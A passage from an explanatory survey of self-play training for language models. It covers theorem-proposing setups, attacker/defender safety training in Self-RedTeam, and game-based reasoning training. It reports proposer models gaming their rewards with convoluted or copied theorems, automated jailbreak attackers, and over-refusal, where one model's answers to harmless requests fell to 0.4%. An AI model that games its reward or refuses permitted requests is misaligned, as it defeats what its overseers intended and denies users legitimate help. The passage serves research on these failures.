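Pu and colleagues then let some programs that had failed the check into the pool. A 5% leak gives each failed program a 1 in 20 chance of entering. In these runs, the solver was rewarded for agreeing with the proposer's claims.

At a 5% leak, the gap between reward and accuracy jumped from 0.16 to 0.44, while accuracy on held-out problems of the same kind fell only from 67.4% to 66.8%. That accuracy was still 65.1% at a 20% leak, but only 0.4% at 40%. A broader average that included other kinds of problems did not show this collapse. It was 32.9% at a 40% leak, slightly above its starting value of 31.3%, and fell below that value only at a 70% leak.

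The gap therefore gave a much earlier warning than the held-out tests. Measuring it requires correct answers. The rewards did not use these, but Pu and colleagues could get them by running the programs. For tasks that no program can check, someone would have to label a sample by hand. The gap also needs to be compared with a baseline, because it was 0.16 even in the run with no leak.

In another run, the filter was strict for 150 steps and then leaked 5%. By step 450 the run's accuracy was 42.0%, compared with 67.4% for a run whose filter stayed strict. This is odd because a 5% leak from the beginning had done almost no harm. A leak that starts late may be more damaging, or results may vary a lot between runs.

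Even with a strict filter, a proposer can run short of useful tasks. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's tasks entered the pool, mostly because few were at a suitable difficulty for the solver. The solver kept improving for a while by practicing on stored tasks, then stagnated.

### Theorems with too many alternatives

A filter can check that a task has a definite answer, but not that a model will learn anything from solving it. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs so that a computer can check every step.

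The goal was to have a model with 7 billion parameters prove as many of 3,323 theorems as possible. In each round, the solver made eight attempts at every theorem. For each theorem the solver had never proved, the proposer wrote a related one that was supposed to be easier.

The proposer's reward was a difficulty score multiplied by a quality score. The difficulty score was 0 if every proof attempt failed or if the theorem was among the easiest 30% in that round. Otherwise, it was 1 minus the solve rate. A third copy of the model, called the Guide, scored quality based on how relevant the new theorem was to its target and how cleanly it was stated. A theorem that the solver proved once in eight attempts therefore earned 7/8 of its quality score.

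Without the quality judge, the proposer drifted towards convoluted statements. Over 80% of its theorems eventually had either-or conclusions, compared with under 10% of the target theorems, and its conclusions grew to nearly ten times the normal length. Proving any one of A, B or C is enough to prove "A or B or C", so the proposer could presumably make an easy theorem look difficult by placing the provable part among other alternatives.

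Neither Lean nor the difficulty score could detect this. The proofs were valid, and the proposer was producing far more theorems of usable difficulty than it did with the judge. Three other statistics revealed the problem:

- **The form of the theorems:** the share of either-or conclusions and their average length moved far away from those of the target theorems.
- **Progress on the targets:** the solver had more theorems to train on but proved fewer of the original 3,323.
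- **The spread of solve rates:** with a different training algorithm, the solver became almost deterministic, so it proved most theorems either every time or never. The proposer earns nothing in either case, and it stopped learning.

Adding the judge kept the length and form of the theorems close to those of the targets. The solver trained with the judge was ahead of the one trained without it at every point in training, but the benefit was modest. Bailey and colleagues fitted curves to estimate what share of the targets each system would eventually prove, and got 67.1% with the judge and 65.5% without it. They treat differences below 1.1 percentage points with caution.

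Even with a drifting proposer, the system without a judge substantially outperformed ordinary reinforcement learning on the target theorems. The estimated limit of that baseline was about 7 points below the full system's. A proposer that never learned did worse than the drifting one because the solver soon mastered the kinds of theorems the fixed proposer could write. A proposer with neither a judge nor a target theorem to work from wrote difficult theorems, but they gave no improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning.

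The judge also depended on human inspection. Bailey and colleagues read the theorems from a long trial run, noted their flaws and instructed the judge to penalize those flaws. The instructions favored simple conclusions, so the low share of either-or conclusions mainly shows that the judge followed them. The number of targets proved is better evidence that quality improved. The judge might miss a new kind of drift until someone read the theorems again.

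### Copied theorems

A different reward led to a different failure on the same 3,323 theorems. *CompassPlay* (2026) rewards a proposer for tasks that push the solver in a useful direction. It compares a small training step on the new task's solution with one on a reference solution, and gives a higher reward the more closely their directions match.

In the Lean experiment, the reference was the proof of a theorem that the solver had already proved. The proposer could see that theorem, so the simplest way to match the reference was to copy the theorem. By iteration 75, 96% of the theorems eligible for a reward were near copies. With an ordinary difficulty reward, the share of near copies had fallen below 1% by iteration 40.

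Text overlap revealed this. It is the number of distinct words and symbols two statements share, divided by the number that appear in either. If two statements contain ten distinct symbols between them and share nine, their overlap is 0.9. Anything above 0.8 counted as a copy. In a separate check that ignored variable names, 77.5% of the theorems were the original with its variables renamed.

Multiplying the reward by 1 minus the overlap kept the copy rate below 0.5% for the rest of the run. Counting the theorems proved wouldn't have revealed the copying, because the copying system averaged three more than the system with a difficulty reward. After the correction, the average lead was about 14. Each method was run only once, so these differences in theorems proved could be due to chance, but the drop in copying is far too large for that.

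Outside benchmarks can show whether training the proposer helps. In *CompassPlay*'s coding experiments, training only the solver gave an average accuracy of 55.0% on coding tests, and also rewarding the proposer for difficulty raised this to 56.9%. The two methods scored 47.7% and 48.0% on mathematics tests, so training the proposer apparently improved the solver at coding but not at mathematics.

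### Attackers and defenders

Safety training can be closer to a traditional game, in which one role tries to elicit harmful responses from a model and the other tries to avoid giving them. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduced Self-RedTeam, a system of this kind first released in 2025.

A single model acts as the attacker, which rewrites a harmful or harmless request, and as the defender, which responds to it. A separate judge model labels whether the request was harmful, whether the response was harmful and whether the defender refused. The defender earns reward for responding safely, refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The attacker's score in the game is the opposite of the defender's.

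Across four ordinary chat models, scores on tests with harmful requests improved by an average of 33% to 45% relative to the original models. Playing against a changing opponent seems to help. On one difficult test, a 14-billion-parameter model originally gave harmful responses to 74% of requests. This fell to 51% after training on a fixed set of requests and to 37% after self-play.

Self-play also kept the attacker from relying mostly on one tactic. An attacker trained against a frozen defender used the same tactic in 86% of its attempts, while under self-play no tactic made up more than 30%.

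After training, an automated tester that plans over several turns still succeeded against three of the models in 62% to 80% of cases, down from 76% to 88% before training. As with KataGo, a defender that does well against its training opponent can lose to a stronger one.

### When refusing everything is an equilibrium

Liu and colleagues prove that the defender is safe if the game reaches a Nash equilibrium. In the proof, an unsafe response gives the defender −1, a safe one gives it at least 0, and a refusal gives it 0. Suppose an equilibrium defender responds unsafely to some request. The attacker could then send that request every time and leave the defender with −1. But the defender could switch to refusing everything and get 0, so the original pair of strategies was not an equilibrium.

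This guarantee covers safety as scored by the reward model, not usefulness. *The Attacker in the Mirror* (La Malfa, La Malfa et al., 2026) shows that a defender that refuses everything can also be part of an equilibrium. The table illustrates the argument with a small version of the game. It gives the defender's payoff, and the attacker's payoff is its negative.

| Defender | Harmful request | Harmless request |
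|---|---:|---:|
| Refuses everything | 0 | 0 |
| Answers everything | −1 | +1 |
| Refuses only harmful requests | 0 | +1 |

It is a Nash equilibrium for the attacker to send only harmful requests and the defender to refuse everything. The defender can't gain by changing, because no strategy earns more than 0 against harmful requests. The attacker can't gain either, because a defender that refuses everything gets 0 whatever the attacker sends.

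The defender that refuses only harmful requests weakly dominates the one that refuses everything. It is also part of an equilibrium in which the attacker sends only harmful requests, because harmless ones would give the defender a point. The two defenders behave identically in those matches, so they get the same training score. A tester would have to send harmless requests to tell them apart.

The argument requires that refusal always earn 0 and that the attacker be free to avoid harmless requests. Self-RedTeam's actual training changes both conditions. Half of the starting requests are harmless, and the attacker earns a reward for preserving their intent. The defender also loses points for refusing a harmless request. If a safe response and a correct decision about refusal are each worth 1 point, and their opposites −1, the payoffs become:

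| Defender | Harmful request | Harmless request |
|---|---:|---:|
| Refuses everything | +2 | 0 |
| Answers everything | −2 | +2 |
| Refuses only harmful requests | +2 | +2 |

An attacker that faces blanket refusal now does better by sending harmless requests, and the defender then does better by answering them, so blanket refusal is no longer part of an equilibrium. The result from La Malfa and colleagues therefore applies to the simplified game in the safety proof, but not directly to the game used in Self-RedTeam.

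These penalties don't remove the problem. Before training, one Llama model answered 98% of harmless but suspicious-looking requests. After training, it answered 94% when trained with private reasoning before each move, but only 53% when trained without it. A different safety method, which doesn't use self-play, made the same model refuse nearly all requests. On another test, the share of harmless requests it answered fell from 92% to 0.4%. Testing only on harmful requests would have missed this, because the model's scores on them were nearly perfect.

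La Malfa and colleagues also re-tested Self-RedTeam models. Each cell below gives the percentage before and after self-play. Harmful responses should fall, and answers to harmless requests should stay high.

| Model size | Harmful responses, original paper | Harmful responses, re-test | Harmless requests answered, original paper | Harmless requests answered, re-test |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 billion | 87 → 54 | 95 → 89 | 87 → 89 | 96 → 93 |
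| 7 billion | 86 → 49 | 90 → 73 | 95 → 96 | 91 → 89 |
| 14 billion | 74 → 37 | 85 → 66 | 96 → 96 | 98 → 97 |

In the re-test, self-play also made the models safer, but by less than the original paper reports. Refusals of harmless requests rose slightly, whereas the original paper reports a slight drop. The two teams' scores before training also differ, so their testing procedures probably weren't identical.

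### One model in both roles

Sharing one set of weights between attacker and defender saves memory, but La Malfa and colleagues argue that it weakens the attacker. When an attack succeeds, training makes that attack more likely and simultaneously makes the defender less likely to fall for it. Both changes affect the same weights, so they can interfere. To a first approximation, a training step for the defender changes the attacker's expected score by

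learning rate × (attacker's gradient · defender's gradient)

where each gradient is the direction that most improves that role. If the two directions conflict, improving the defender makes the attacker worse. If they agree, it makes the attacker better. The formula shows that the roles affect each other, but experiments have to show whether the effect is harmful.

As an alternative, La Malfa and colleagues froze the original model and gave each role its own adapter, a small set of additional weights. They tested the attacker with its own adapter and the shared-weight attacker on the same untrained model, using 100 harmful requests. For models with 3 billion parameters, the attacker with its own adapter succeeded 35% of the time and the shared-weight attacker 18%. For models with 7 billion, the rates were 24% and 9%.

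In cross-play between the two systems, the adapter attackers succeeded 17% to 18% of the time and the shared-weight attackers 6%. Sharing weights may not explain this gap, because the shared-weight system also retrained the whole model. Training a single adapter for both roles would better test whether sharing is the cause.

Stronger attackers didn't consistently produce stronger defenders. On the harmful-response test in the table above, the smallest model did better with separate adapters (72% instead of 89%, where lower is better), but the two larger ones did slightly worse. The effect of separate adapters on refusals is also unclear. For the 7-billion-parameter model with adapters, the paper gives two figures for harmless requests answered, 88.4% and 91.5%, and the shared-weight model's 88.8% falls between them.

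### From board games to mathematics

Language models can also play ordinary games against themselves. Researchers usually do this to improve the models' general reasoning, so they mainly test the models on a benchmark in another subject rather than on winning the game.

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained models through self-play on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a simple negotiation game. A 4-billion-parameter model's average score on eight benchmarks, mostly in mathematics, rose from 34.0% to 44.5%. Training the same model to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model raised its score only to 39.7%. Two of the models gained about 10 points from self-play, while a Llama model gained 2 and a model that already had extensive training in reasoning gained 1.4.

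The win rate was a misleading measure of these gains. The table compares self-play with training against a fixed opponent, a version of Google's Gemini.

| Training step | Self-play agent against its version from 16 steps earlier | Agent trained against Gemini, playing Gemini |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 16 | 52.3% | 0% |
| 128 | 51.7% | 37.5% |
| 384 | 50.9% | 62.5% |

The agent trained against Gemini appeared to make much more progress, but it gained less on the reasoning benchmarks. Liu and colleagues attribute its rising win rate to the agent exploiting a fixed opponent's habits.

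A fixed opponent can also be too weak to reveal differences between the agents. Three agents had each trained on one game, and none had trained on Pig Dice. All three won about 98% of their Pig Dice games against another Gemini model. When they played Pig Dice against one another, the agent trained on poker won 92% of its games and the agent trained on negotiation won 1%.

A drop in the length of the models' written reasoning revealed another failure. SPIRAL normally compares each result with the average for that game and seat, so that an agent doesn't get credit for having the easier seat. Without this adjustment, the reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and the model just stated its move. Its score on general reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%.

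*Stratagem* (Feng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) failed to reproduce SPIRAL's large gain on the mathematics benchmark AMC-23. It ran SPIRAL's official code on the same 4-billion-parameter model, whose score fell from 50% before training to 45% after. The original paper had reported a rise from 42% to 62%. AMC-23 has only 40 problems, so the 5-point drop is two problems and doesn't show that self-play hurts performance.

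Feng and colleagues argue that a reward for winning can't distinguish general reasoning from tricks that work in only one game. A poker player might fold because a bet usually means a strong hand, or might calculate the expected value of each option. Both can win, but only the calculation is useful in mathematics. They had another language model score the reasoning and gave more weight to games with more general reasoning, which raised the AMC-23 score to 60%. However, a model could learn to write reasoning that only sounds general to the judge.

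Most of the improvement in *GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) came from imitation rather than self-play. *GameSmith* used a language model to create 26 new games, then trained a 4-billion-parameter model in two stages. The model first imitated games that a larger model had played against itself, which raised its average on 13 benchmarks from 45.5% to 62.5%. It then trained by playing against itself. This added 2.4 of the 19.4 points gained, bringing the average to 64.9%.

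Li and colleagues also ran a control at the imitation stage. With the same amount of training data, imitating the larger model on SPIRAL's three games gave an average of 60.6%, and imitating its answers to reasoning problems unrelated to games gave 60.8%. For those three games, the benefit at this stage seems to have come from imitating the larger model's reasoning, regardless of subject.
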